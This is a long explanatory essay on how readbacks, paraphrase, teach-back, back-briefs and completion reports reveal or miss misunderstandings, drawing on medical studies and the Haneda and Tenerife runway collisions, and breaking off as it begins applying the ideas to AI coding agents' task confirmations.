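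That result is awkward for the idea that closed loops make good teams. The training seems to have helped, but not by making communication clearer. Perhaps the measure of clarity was too coarse, or both groups already communicated well enough in an exercise. Still, the result does not support the claim that advocates of the procedure most need, which is that practising the tools leads teams to speak more clearly and therefore treat patients better. The American Heart Association's *Part 12*, on resuscitation education, acknowledges a similar gap in training generally, where learners struggle to consistently apply what they have practised.

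The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that people who repeat information are more likely to know it. In 88 simulations, researchers gave recovery-room nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about a patient, then staged a crisis in which they had to call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. When staff passed on a fact, the anaesthetist was about 8 times more likely to know it after reading it back, and about 3 times more likely after acknowledging it in some other way, than after giving no reply.

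The anaesthetists chose what to repeat, and they may have picked facts they already thought important and would have remembered anyway. The researchers asked for more work to confirm the finding. Still, the result suggests a benefit that the radio research hardly considers: repeating a fact may help the person who has to use it remember it, even if the sender isn't listening.

Closing the loop doesn't require the full textbook form. The Swedish researchers in Norrköping cite a study of obstetric teams in which the best performers aimed to close the loop, but in shorter forms than the manuals teach. They suspect that insisting on the full form for every message would add to the load on the team and make it less efficient. This is reasonable, given how much of the talk in an emergency room is routine, but it means that each team has to judge, while busy, which messages are important enough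 for the full loop.

### Results read over the telephone

A telephone call from a hospital laboratory is much closer to radio communication. Two people who can't see each other have to communicate one number, and the receiver can't wait to see what happens. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) took aviation as its model for such calls.

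The body that accredits American hospitals, now called the Joint Commission, included the readback of critical test results in its safety goals for 2004, according to Relias Media's trade article *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*. A critical result is one so abnormal that somebody may need to act on it at once. The article warned that hospitals could have trouble at their next inspection if staff didn't know which results were critical.

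From March 2014, UR Medicine Labs in Rochester, New York, required anyone who telephoned for a result to give their first name, last name and title, along with the patient's full name and a second identifier, such as a date of birth (*Verbal Results Read-back Verification*, 2014). These details serve the same purpose as a call sign, since a doctor can repeat a potassium level correctly and still write it in the wrong patient's notes.

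Laboratory calls suit readback because staff can decide in advance what needs repeating. Surgical teams found this much harder. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* (2012), a survey of 92 staff at an American public hospital, identified deciding what to read back in the many situations around an operation as one of the greatest obstacles to a training programme. Some team members were also reluctant to use readbacks. Surgery has no equivalent of ICAO's compulsory list, since the message that matters may be a swab count, an allergy or a change of plan.

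### The 2025 resuscitation guidelines

Most national resuscitation guidelines draw on reviews by the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which brings together resuscitation councils from around the world. Its chapter on training and teams (Greif, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), in *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*, lists 34 topics, none specifically about closed-loop communication. The closest is the teaching of team competencies, a broader subject on which ILCOR completed a systematic review in 2024. In 2025 it did only an evidence update on that subject, a lighter search for new research that can't by itself produce a new full recommendation.

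ILCOR's *Supplemental Table S1* (2025) gives weak recommendations, based on very low-certainty evidence, for two other team measures. It suggests that teams debrief after a cardiac arrest, and that hospitals with enough staff consider adding a coach who watches the quality of chest compressions. The advice on coaches rests on one clinical observational study and two simulation trials, one of them a pilot, and ILCOR asks for research on whether coaches affect survival.

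ILCOR strongly recommends accredited advanced life support courses for staff who treat cardiac arrests, even though it also rates the evidence for them as very low in certainty. It explains that it placed a very high value on an uncertain but potentially life-saving benefit, and that the courses have no prohibitive drawbacks. Supporters of closed-loop communication could argue the same way, since a readback takes only a few seconds. The main reason to hesitate is the concern about overload, which implies that those seconds matter when they occupy everyone in the room.

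The European Resuscitation Council (2025) uses ILCOR's certainty ratings in its guidelines and issues good practice statements on some points that lack evidence. In the United States, the 2025 guidelines added recommendations on debriefing and on who should be on a resuscitation team, according to Guideline Central's *Dec 2025 AHA CPRECC Guideline Spotlight* (2025).

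## Correct words, different understanding: what a readback cannot show

Researchers who study radio traffic count a correct readback as a success, and those who study trauma teams count a repeated order as a closed loop. Neither count shows whether the receiver understood the words. In two well-documented runway collisions, on Tenerife in 1977 and at Haneda airport in Tokyo in 2024, a crew read back its instructions accurately but misunderstood them, and acted on a permission the controller had not given.

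### "Number one" at Haneda

On the evening of 2 January 2024, the day after a major earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, a coast guard crew of six was taxiing out to fly relief supplies to Niigata. A Japan Airlines Airbus A350 with 379 people on board was approaching 34 Right, the runway the crew would use. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) reconstructs what followed from the radio and cockpit recordings.

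The controller had cleared the A350 to land and planned to have the coast guard aircraft take off after it, before the next arrival. Four other departures were ahead on the taxiway, so the controller chose a nearer entrance to the runway, C5, and told the crew, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is where an aircraft on a taxiway stops before the runway. The first officer answered, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you." The controller found no error in the readback and saw the aircraft turn towards C5.

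Seven seconds after the readback began, the captain called for the Before Takeoff Checklist, which the crew was supposed to start only after receiving clearance to enter the runway. The aircraft passed the holding point 48 seconds later and lined up on the runway. It had been stopped there for about 40 seconds when the A350 landed and hit it. Five of the coast guard crew died, and the captain survived with serious injuries. Everyone on the A350 got out before the fire destroyed it.

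The controller used "number one" to mean that the coast guard aircraft was first among the departures, but the captain thought that he had priority over other aircraft and could enter the runway. Controllers at Haneda number arrivals and departures separately, so an aircraft can be number one for take-off while another is about to land in front of it. Their handbook has a set phrase for the landing order, which names the aircraft to follow, but none for the take-off order. The captain had little chance of discovering his mistake from the radio, because the controller had cleared the A350 to land before the coast guard crew switched to the controller's frequency.

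The captain and the controller also had different reasons in mind for the early slot. The captain's aircraft was going to C5 while others were heading for C1, at the end of the runway. He put this down to the relief supplies, which he had mentioned when he submitted the flight plan. The controller had checked the plan and decided that a supply flight needed no priority. The coast guard aircraft got the early slot because the first aircraft in the queue was a long-haul jet whose wake might have disturbed the next landing, and the coast guard aircraft fitted the gap better. Neither gave a reason on the radio, and the captain's explanation accounted for the one thing that might have puzzled him.

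As a result, the controller expected the aircraft to stop at C5, while the captain expected to continue through it onto the runway. The readback could not reveal this difference, because a crew with either understanding would correctly say it was taxiing to holding point C5.

The captain told the investigators that the controller had said "line up and wait", the standard instruction to enter a runway and stop there, and later "cleared for takeoff". The recordings contain neither phrase, nor any exchange between the tower and the crew after the readback. He may have misheard the instruction while the first officer heard it correctly, or he may have heard it correctly and later remembered what he had taken it to mean. His words in the cockpit after the readback fit either account. He repeated "Number one" and "C5" but left out "holding point", the only part of the instruction that told him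 to stop. The Japan Transport Safety Board lists this shortened check among the factors that may have contributed.

A few minutes earlier, the same crew had handled a similar instruction well. Another controller told them to hold short of runway 34 Left. The first officer read back "Hold short of Runway 34L", the captain repeated it, and they crossed only after the controller cleared them. That wording includes both the stop and the runway, while the instruction at C5 mentioned neither directly. Japan's standards prescribe "hold short" when traffic prevents an aircraft from entering the runway, and "taxi to holding point" when an aircraft that will take off from an intersection can't enter at once. One crew's actions on one evening can't show that "hold short" would have stopped them at C5, but the readback would at least have included the stop and the runway.

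The controller also watched the aircraft, but for most of the next minute this gave no better evidence than the readback, because the aircraft had to turn onto C5 under either understanding. The difference first became visible at the holding point. Two seconds before the aircraft got there, another control unit asked the controller to accept shorter gaps between arrivals, and the controller looked down at a screen to consider the request. A warning that two aircraft were using the runway appeared seven seconds after the aircraft crossed the holding line and stayed on until the collision. It made no sound, and the controllers had learned to disregard it because it often appeared when nothing was wrong.

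Another exchange failed in the last 15 seconds. A controller in the approach unit saw on a display that the coast guard aircraft seemed to be on the runway, and assumed that the A350 would abandon its landing. The approach controller asked the tower what was happening to the A350, but didn't mention the coast guard aircraft. The tower controller, who knew of no aircraft on the runway, didn't see the point of the question and kept watching the A350.

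The investigation is still open. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), a second interim report, adds that the first officer read the instruction back correctly but carried out the checklist for a runway clearance. He died in the collision, so that checklist is the best evidence of what he understood. The investigators are also looking at fatigue, the captain's lack of recent flying on that aircraft type, and the possibility that the two pilots did not check together for other aircraft on final approach. They had made that check aloud at the first runway they crossed.

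### "At take-off" on Tenerife

Two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and the other from Pan Am, collided on a foggy runway on Tenerife on 27 March 1977. The crash killed 583 people, more than any other collision between aircraft. The KLM crew had taxied to the end of the runway and turned round to take off while the Pan Am crew was still taxiing towards them. The controller couldn't see either aircraft.

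The KLM crew needed two permissions. A route clearance tells a crew where to fly once it is in the air, and a take-off clearance lets it start down the runway. The first officer told the tower that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their route clearance. The controller replied with the route, which included a turn "after take-off" but no permission to take off. The first officer read the route back and added, "We are now at take-off." By then the captain had begun the take-off.

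The controller took "at take-off" to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, but the KLM crew meant that it was taking off. The unusual English may have come from Dutch, which forms a continuous tense with a phrase that translates literally as "at the". The controller said "OK" and then told the crew to stand by for take-off until he called. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew reported that it was still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions overlapped, and the KLM crew heard a squeal over both.

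The Spanish investigators found that the fundamental cause was the KLM captain's decision to take off without clearance. The Dutch authorities gave more weight to the misunderstanding between the crew and the tower. Under either account, the crew and the controller agreed on the route and its wording but differed over whether the crew could go, because the crew treated a route clearance as permission to take off. The controller could not find that error by comparing the readback with the clearance, because the clearance contained no takeoff permission for the crew to repeat incorrectly.

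Unlike the readback, the added sentence used words the controller had not said, so the first officer was reporting what the crew was doing, which is the evidence that was missing at Haneda. The report failed because the crew and the controller understood it differently. "At take-off" could mean a place or an activity, and the controller understood it in the sense that fitted what he had authorised.

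Two people can also agree on the words but mean different objects. An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The controller had warned the helicopter crew about the jet, and the crew confirmed seeing it. According to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC, investigators conclude* (2026), it is unclear whether the crew was looking at the jet or at another aircraft. The crew would have given the same reply in either case. Another transmission also blocked part of an instruction to pass behind the jet, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. However, the National Transportation Safety Board identified the probable cause mainly as a helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

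### Repeating an instruction and showing what it means

Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989) distinguishes five kinds of evidence that a listener can give of having understood, and orders them roughly from weakest to strongest. The table applies them to the instruction at Haneda, using invented replies for the acknowledgement and the demonstration.

| Kind of evidence | What the controller could have seen or heard | Would a crew that meant to enter the runway have given it? |
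|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | The crew stays on the frequency and asks nothing | Yes |
| A relevant next step | The aircraft turns towards C5 | Yes, as far as the holding point |
| Acknowledgement | "Roger, JA722A" | Yes |
| Demonstration | "We'll stop at C5 and wait for the landing traffic" | Almost certainly not |
| Verbatim display | "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one" | Yes |

The readback is a verbatim display, the strongest kind on this list, but a crew that had misunderstood could have given it as easily as one that had understood. The ranking makes sense if the speaker mainly wants to know whether the listener caught the exact words, as in Clark and Brennan's example of telephone numbers.

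A demonstration of understanding requires the listener to do something with the meaning, such as putting it in other words, drawing a consequence or taking the step that follows. People can repeat a short sentence in a language they don't speak by remembering the sounds, but they can't say in their own words what it asks them to do. The captain at Haneda could repeat "C5" and "number one" from memory, but to describe the next minute he would have had to use his own understanding of it, which did not include the A350.

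Demonstrating understanding in one's own words isn't better than a readback in general. If a pilot says "We'll turn west and slow down a bit," the controller can tell that he has grasped the purpose of the clearance, but not whether he heard heading 270 or 280. Because the listener has replaced the original words, a paraphrase is good evidence that he understood the sense but weak evidence that he heard the digits correctly. At Tenerife, the problem was that the demonstration itself needed interpreting.

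What people do next often shows most clearly how they understood an instruction, but the person who needs to know may not be able to see it. At Haneda, the captain's order to begin the checklist immediately showed how he had understood the instruction, but only the people in the cockpit could hear it. Sixteen seconds later, as part of that checklist, the first officer changed the aircraft's anti-collision lights from red to white. This was a visible sign that the crew believed it had a clearance, about half a minute before the aircraft crossed the line. But it was a single light change on a dark airfield, and the controller was following several other aircraft.

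A resuscitation leader, who can often watch a nurse pick up the syringe, depends less than a controller on what people say.

### Why the confirmations never end

If an instruction needs a readback, the readback seems to need a confirmation too. A pilot who has read back an altitude doesn't know whether the controller heard it. The controller can say "readback correct", but then doesn't know whether the pilot heard that. The pilot can acknowledge the confirmation, but however many messages they exchange, whoever spoke last doesn't know whether the other heard it.

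Computer scientists know a version of this as the two generals problem. Two generals must attack a city together or be defeated, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. One proposes attacking at dawn. The other accepts but can't be sure that his acceptance arrived, so he hesitates for fear of attacking alone. Suppose some exchange of messages were enough to make both attack. The last message could be lost without its sender knowing, and he would attack anyway, so the other general would have to attack without receiving it. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and so on until there are none left, so no number of messengers can make the plan certain.

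People can end a conversation without being certain they understood each other. Clark and Schaefer propose that each piece of evidence of understanding needs weaker evidence in return. A statement may get a repetition, the repetition a nod, and the nod only the listener's continued presence, which needs no reply, so the chain ends after a few steps. They can stop there because, by Clark and Brennan's standard, they only need to understand each other "well enough for current purposes."

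Another reason is that a late confirmation often changes nothing. A pilot who has read back 10,000 feet will descend whether or not the controller says "correct", so nobody needs to confirm that the word arrived. ICAO's rule that a correct readback needs no reply ends the chain of confirmations at the same point, but it also creates the ambiguous silence that misled Merrell.

Ending an exchange without a readback of the last message is dangerous when that message would change what somebody does. At Tenerife, the controller told the KLM crew to "stand by for take-off", which meant not to go, and the crew never read it back. The missing readback could have warned the controller if he had waited for it, but he instead asked the Pan Am crew to report when it had left the runway.

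Even an endless chain of readbacks and confirmations would show only whether the words had arrived. The coast guard captain could have repeated "number one" ten times, and the controller could have confirmed it each time, without either learning that they meant different things by it.

### What a correct echo is worth

A small calculation makes the difference between the two kinds of error clearer. The inputs are invented. Suppose that receivers misunderstand 2% of instructions, or 200 in every 10,000. Suppose also that a receiver who has understood repeats the instruction correctly 99% of the time and makes a slip of the tongue the other 1%. The value of a correct echo then depends on how often a receiver who has misunderstood would also produce one:

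chance of misunderstanding after a correct echo = (m × a) ÷ (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

Here m is the share of instructions misunderstood, a is the chance that someone who misunderstood an instruction echoes it correctly, and b is the chance that someone who understood it does.

A receiver who has misheard a word will usually read back the wrong word. Suppose 2% of messages are misunderstood, and the readback is still correct in 5% of those cases, perhaps because the pilot flying misheard but the other pilot heard correctly and gave the readback. If 99% of readbacks are correct when the message was understood, the chance of misunderstanding after a correct readback is (0.02 × 0.05) ÷ (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.99), or about 0.1%, a twentieth of the original 2%.

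Receivers who hear the words correctly but misunderstand their purpose still give a correct readback 99% of the time, the same rate as everyone else. A correct readback therefore leaves the chance of misunderstanding at 2%.

| Per 10,000 instructions | Misheard word | Misunderstood purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood | 200 | 200 |
| Misunderstood, but echoed correctly | 10 | 198 |
| Understood and echoed correctly | 9,702 | 9,702 |
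| Chance of misunderstanding after a correct echo | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of misunderstanding after a wrong echo | 66% | 2% |

The bottom row shows the same result for wrong echoes. When the problem is misheard words, about two in three wrong echoes come from a receiver who has misunderstood, and the rest are slips of the tongue. When the problem is a misunderstood purpose, a wrong echo is also uninformative, because a receiver who understood is just as likely to make the same slip. How much the sender learns from an echo depends on the ratio of a to b, and when the two are equal, the sender learns nothing, however carefully they listen.

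Real traffic contains both kinds of misunderstanding. If half of the 200 are misheard words and half are wrong purposes, a correct echo lowers the chance of misunderstanding only to about 1.1%, and wrong purposes make up 95% of what remains. Asking the receiver to repeat the instruction again hardly helps. The chance after two correct echoes is about 1.0%, and even that figure probably overstates the benefit because it assumes that the second echo is independent of the first. A receiver who misheard a number but happened to say it correctly may well do so again.

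Cardosi's en route tapes give a rough check on the invented figures. If pilots misheard 2% of clearances, about 290 readbacks in 10,000 would be wrong, including slips, compared with 76 on the tapes. If 95% of misheard clearances led to a wrong readback, pilots on the tapes misheard at most about 80 in 10,000 of the clearances they read back. The tapes can't show how often pilots misunderstood a clearance's purpose, because the count of wrong readbacks would be the same however often that happened.

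Crews at airports must rarely misunderstand an instruction they have read back correctly, or they would enter runways by mistake far more often than they do. At Haneda, 593 aircraft took off from the C5 entrance during ten days in 2022, more than a quarter of all departures from that runway. Their movements put some limit on how often crews misunderstand the instruction to hold there, which no analysis of the readbacks could have done.

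### What readback was designed for

One defence of readback is that it exists to catch errors in the words and should be judged on those. Most of what controllers transmit is headings, heights, speeds and frequencies, where the most common danger is a wrong digit, and readback is very useful for catching that kind of error.

A readback that repeats the instruction is also quick to check, because the controller knows in advance what a correct reply sounds like. The exchange about C5 took about seven seconds from the start of the instruction to the end of the readback, and two more aircraft called the same controller within the next 40 seconds. If every crew had described its plan in its own words, the replies would have taken up more time on the frequency. The controller would also have had to work out what each crew meant, and some descriptions would have been as unclear as "at take-off".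 Crews working in a second language would have had more trouble composing them. Controllers who already miss some wrong digits would probably miss some wrong plans too.

Defenders can add that pilots and controllers already share definitions of phrases such as "hold short" and "line up and wait", so when a pilot repeats one, the controller can usually infer the intended action. On this view, the weak point in both accidents was the wording. "At take-off" was not a standard expression, and "number one" had no standard meaning for departures in Japan.

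This is a good argument, and it explains why correct readbacks so seldom precede a disaster, but it doesn't fully cover Haneda. "Holding point" is a standard term with a fixed meaning, and the first officer repeated it, yet the aircraft still went past it. Standard words narrow what a listener can reasonably take an instruction to mean, but a listener who already expects priority can still overlook one.

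The defence shows only that the procedure is worth the seconds it takes, which is less than people tend to conclude from a correct readback. It doesn't justify treating the crew's intentions as settled, though a busy controller has to treat something as settled to deal with the next aircraft. About half a minute after the readback, the Haneda controller checked the five aircraft under their control and was satisfied that each was doing as expected. The coast guard crew had read back correctly and entered the right taxiway. The controller planned to return to them once the A350 had passed C5, when it would be time to tell them to line up.

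## Checks that ask for more than the words

Repeating an instruction back seldom reveals that the receiver has misunderstood its purpose. Several other checks do better because the receiver must supply something the instruction did not contain. Receivers may have to put the instruction in their own words, explain it, describe how they will carry it out, say what they would do if something changed, or report what they have done.

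An invented example shows how the checks differ. A clinic manager, Ruth, tells a nurse, Sam, "Move the vaccines to the second fridge by four. They're coming at half past." She means the electricians, who will cut the power to the main fridge overnight. Sam took a call that morning about a vaccine delivery, so he thinks she means the couriers and wants him to make room. He has misunderstood who is coming and why the vaccines have to move, and so also how many to move.

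| Check | Sam's reply | What Ruth can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | "Vaccines to the second fridge by four. They're coming at half past." | He heard every word |
| Paraphrase | "So I shift the vaccines out of the main fridge before they get here." | He knows which fridge to take them from, and roughly when |
| Teach-back | "The couriers are bringing new stock, so I'm making room for it." | He has the wrong visitors and the wrong reason |
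| Back-brief | "I'll clear the bottom two shelves, which is enough for the delivery." | Most of the vaccines would stay in a fridge without power |
| "What if they don't all fit?" | "I'll leave the rest where they are." | He thinks the main fridge will stay cold |
| Report on completion | "The vaccines are in the second fridge." | He has moved some vaccines, perhaps all |

### Paraphrase

The receiver has to work out what an instruction means to paraphrase it, so a paraphrase can expose differences over what the words refer to or what to do. If Sam had said "the fridge in the staff kitchen", Ruth could have told him it was the wrong one. But the receiver chooses which words to replace. Sam kept "they", the word he had misunderstood, because it didn't seem ambiguous to him. It could still mean either the electricians or the couriers, so his paraphrase didn't reveal the misunderstanding.

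A paraphrase takes only a few seconds to say, but it is harder to check than an echo because Ruth has to decide whether different words mean the same thing.

Rewording can also introduce errors. If Sam says "this afternoon" instead of "by four", Ruth can't tell whether he didn't take in the deadline or is speaking loosely. If she lets it pass, he may remember the looser version and believe she approved it.

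A small change of wording can do more damage on the radio. "To" sounds like "two", so a pilot who rewords a clearance can seem to add a digit. Standard wording also makes errors easier to notice, because any deviation is a reason to listen again. If every crew chose its own words, controllers would hear deviations constantly and learn to ignore them.

### Teach-back

In teach-back, patients explain in their own words what a doctor or nurse has just told them. The clinician corrects any misunderstanding and asks again until the explanation is right. Patients demonstrate practical skills, such as using an inhaler. Teach-back covers a whole explanation rather than one sentence, so it can expose misunderstandings about which thing is meant, what to do and why. Like any paraphrase, it is a weak check on exact numbers.

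Asking "Do you understand?" is much quicker, but a patient's "yes" is little better evidence of understanding than a pilot's "roger", because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In *Impaired comprehension of diagnostic procedures and medication instructions*, a study of 102 hospital patients, between 88% and 100% said they had understood, depending on the topic. Only 78% of the younger patients and 54% of the older ones could correctly recall their medication instructions.

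Doctors seldom check whether patients have understood them. For *Closing the loop* (2003), Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits between 38 doctors at a San Francisco public hospital and 74 patients with diabetes who had difficulty with health information. The doctors checked whether the patient had understood a new concept in 12 of 61 visits, and for only 15 of 124 new concepts. Doctors may not realise how rarely they check. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, cites a study in which trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time.

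Schillinger and colleagues also found that patients whose doctors checked were more likely to have better than average blood sugar control. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were 15 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 111. The study did not relate the checks to what patients understood. Doctors may also find it easier to check with patients who are already managing well.

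### What the teach-back trials measured

A wider review, *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020), found that 19 of 20 studies reported a benefit, but the studies measured very different things. The table groups them by the main outcomes the review lists, and three studies appear in two rows.

| Main outcome | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding or recall of the information given | 6 |
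| General health literacy | 1 |
| Self-care, taking medicines or inhaler technique | 8 |
| Health or wellbeing, including readmission, anxiety and quality of life | 5 |
| Satisfaction or the quality of the conversation | 3 |

Only two of the 20 studies had hospital readmissions as a main outcome, and neither was randomised. One followed 23 patients and reported that readmissions fell from 18% to 13%, a difference of about one person in a group that size.

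Eleven studies measured most of their outcomes immediately after the teaching, when patients could still remember the conversation. In a study of people with diabetes, those who had teach-back recalled more than the others immediately afterwards, but no more two weeks later.

Most of these studies compare people taught with and without teach-back, so they don't measure the share of misunderstandings it exposes. The nearest figure comes from a study of 42 adults with asthma or chronic lung disease who were learning to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, leaving about six people who didn't, and after a second round everyone did. The study had no comparison group, but the result supports asking again after a correction.

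Trials with parents are more rigorous, but it is hard to separate the effect of teach-back from the effects of everything taught alongside it. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials. Three measured what parents knew, and seven measured what parents did or how the child fared, with two trials in both groups. The remaining trial measured only mothers' confidence.

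In one trial, 5% of parents who received the intervention got the dose of a daily medicine wrong by more than a fifth, compared with 48% of those given standard advice. The intervention also included plain language, pictures, a demonstration and a standard measuring device, any of which could explain much of the gain. In another trial, 71% of parents in the teach-back group could name a safe dose a few days later, compared with 45% of the others, but the researchers had answers from only 35 of the 66 parents in the teach-back group.

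The trial that comes closest to isolating teach-back asked 85 caregivers to put the right amount of toothpaste on a child's brush. Everyone saw a visual aid, and half also did teach-back. That half came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40). Perhaps the visual aid was already clear enough. Şenol and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis of trials in adults, which found that teach-back had no consistent effect on knowledge.

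Better understanding doesn't reliably lead to better health either. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, found fairly consistent gains in knowledge and self-care but mixed results for readmissions. In one study of heart failure, patients who answered the teach-back questions correctly were no less likely to return to hospital within 30 days. A patient can understand the treatment perfectly and still get sicker. Readmissions fell more clearly in programmes that combined teach-back with other support, such as follow-up after discharge.

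Together, these studies are good evidence that teach-back helps people remember an explanation for a short time, and weaker evidence that it changes what happens to them later.

It is also uncertain how much time teach-back takes. Sessions in the heart failure study lasted 34 minutes on average, and some in other studies lasted two hours, but those times cover whole lessons. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, teach-back may take longer at first but can prevent misunderstandings that waste more time later. Darren DeWalt, a doctor who helped write an AHRQ toolkit, told American Medical News (2012) that clinicians explain things better the first time if they know they will have to check. If so, teach-back helps partly by improving the first explanation.

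### The back-brief

In a back-brief, a subordinate plans how to carry out an order and explains the plan to the commander before acting. Crissman, a retired US major general, describes it in *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said* (2022) as the last of three linked techniques. The commander first states the intent behind the mission, and the subordinates show in a confirmation brief that they have understood it. The back-brief then shows what each of them will contribute.

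A back-brief is particularly good at exposing differences about what to do, because a plan has to specify things the order left open. Ruth never said how many vaccines to move, so when Sam mentions two shelves, she learns what he has assumed. Planning can also reveal a problem neither of them knew about. If Sam looks at the second fridge before he reports back, he may find it already half full.

It is less likely to reveal that two people understand the reason differently. Sam might have decided to move all the vaccines because that was simpler than sorting them, and his plan would still have looked right to Ruth. She would have to ask him why he was doing it to be sure. The order itself may not state the reason. In *Commander's Intent Redux*, Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, cites the psychologist Gary Klein's analysis of 35 statements of commander's intent from US Army training, only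 19% of which included the purpose of the mission. Rolls argues that every task in an order should come with its purpose.

Rolls also cites an experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and West Point professor, which tested what company commanders understood after giving back-briefs. Four battalion commanders each prepared an order for a defence and issued it to four company commanders. The company commanders had a week to write their own orders, which they then briefed back. Shattuck then gave everyone two new situations on paper, one in which the company could no longer carry out its task and one in which it had finished early. The company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders said what they would have expected them to do.

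The responses matched the battalion commander's intent in only 11 of 32 cases (34%). The battalion commanders had at first accepted 17. Shattuck discounted three because the company commander had reached the expected decision by misreading the situation, and three more because the decision differed from the expected one, although the battalion commander felt that the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. The person who hears an explanation can therefore be too generous, much as a controller can hear the readback they expect.

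The experiment measured understanding through decisions on paper, not how operations turned out. It had no comparison group without back-briefs, so it doesn't show that they are useless. Some company commanders failed because they judged the new situation badly, not because they had misunderstood the order. The 34% is a rough figure because only 16 company commanders took part. But the experiment suggests that commanders can hear and accept a plan without knowing what the subordinate will do when the plan no longer works.

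A back-brief also takes the most work of these checks. The subordinate has to make a plan before explaining it, and the commander has to follow the explanation closely enough to notice a wrong assumption. Sam could do this in a few minutes, while a company commander may need days.

### A question about a new case

Shattuck's new situations were a kind of check. The sender describes a situation the instruction did not cover and asks what the receiver would do. The receiver can't answer by repeating the instruction and has to work from what they think its purpose is. This makes the question a good way to find out whether the two understand that purpose differently, and it can take only a few seconds.

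The question has to be one that the listener would answer differently depending on which of the two meanings they understood. If Ruth asks Sam what he will do if he is running late, he will say he'll tell her, whichever visitors he has in mind. If she asks what he will do with vaccines that don't fit, his answer will show whether he thinks the main fridge will stay cold. At Haneda, "What will you do when you reach C5?" would probably have been enough, since a captain who believed he could enter the runway would have had no reason to say he would stop.

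Thinking of the right question is difficult. Ruth knows the electricians are coming, so it may not occur to her that "they" could mean anyone else. The controller at Haneda had just heard a correct readback and had no reason to ask anything. Senders who can't guess how someone might misunderstand them can ask about several cases, but this takes longer.

A wrong answer also needs interpreting. Sam might know about the power cut but not have thought it through, and so say that he would leave the rest. Ruth would have to ask him why before she knew whether to explain the purpose again or help him find a cool box.

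Shattuck proposed using such cases for training. A commander and the subordinates would separately say what they would do in three to five new situations, then watch recordings of their answers together. This would test the subordinates and also show commanders how well they had conveyed their intent.

### The report on completion

A report on completion, which medical teams sometimes use to close the loop, takes only a few seconds. But it comes after the action, so it can help only if there is still time to correct a mistake. If Sam reports at four, Ruth has half an hour before the power goes off.

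How much she learns depends on how much he tells her. "The vaccines are in the second fridge" sounds complete even if he has moved only two shelves. "I've moved the bottom two shelves and the rest are still in the main fridge" would expose the misunderstanding. So it helps to ask how things now stand rather than whether the task is done.

As with Anna's adrenaline, even a detailed report contains only what the receiver believes. In one trial that Şenol and colleagues reviewed, parents learned to give a new liquid medicine through pictures, a demonstration and teach-back. Later, 93% could state the correct dose, but 30% made an error when researchers watched them measure it at home. Most of the parents who made errors must have known the dose and would presumably have reported giving it. The instruction still helped, since 54% of parents who had standard advice made an error. The errors were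 also small on average, at 1% of the dose against 3% with standard advice.

A report that a task is done is also weak evidence that the person knows what the task is for. Rosa and colleagues describe patients who learned through teach-back to check their own pulse for an irregular heartbeat. Three weeks later, 95% were still checking every day, but only 45% could name a symptom of the condition, down from 93% right after the lesson.

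Ruth could learn more by opening both fridges.

### Which check for which instruction

An explanation is worth its cost when misunderstandings are common or a single one is serious. The time it takes to find one is roughly:

talk per misunderstanding found = time per explanation ÷ (share misunderstood × share of those exposed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a receiver's explanation takes 20 seconds and exposes three out of four misunderstandings. If people misunderstand half of what they hear, about the worst that researchers report for patients leaving a doctor's surgery, the sender finds one misunderstanding for every 53 seconds of explanation. If they misunderstand one instruction in 50, finding one takes 22 minutes, and at one in 1,000 it takes more than seven hours.

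A busy frequency leaves no time for crews to explain their plans. The approach controllers on the 1996 tapes gave 196 clearances an hour. If crews took 20 seconds to explain their plan for each one, an hour's explanations would take 65 minutes. Repeating the message back suits this work because most messages are short and contain coded values. Crews also have little freedom in how to carry them out, so an explanation would reveal less.

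Tasks that leave room for judgement are different because the receiver will have to make decisions that the instruction doesn't mention, and will base them on what they think the instruction is for. Examples are an order to defend an area, a treatment that a patient manages at home, and Ruth's request. In these cases, the sender needs to hear something that the receiver has worked out for themselves.

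Many instructions need both kinds of check. A nurse sending a child home with medicine can ask the parent to repeat the dose in millilitres, because "about a spoonful" would be a dangerous paraphrase. To check that the parent understood when to bring the child back, the nurse can ask what the parent would do if the fever returned during the night.

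## What an AI agent's confirmation of a task shows

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. A language model chooses each step. People give agents instructions in ordinary words, as Ruth did with Sam, and agents usually reply with what looks like a confirmation. Most of the evidence about these replies comes from coding agents, which write, change and run software.

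Suppose Priya, who runs an online shop, tells a coding agent, "Take down the old checkout page, and don't touch the orders database." She wants customers to stop seeing the page, but her staff still use its code to refund old orders. The agent could confirm the task in several ways.

| Confirmation | What the agent writes | Nearest step of the loop | What Priya can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
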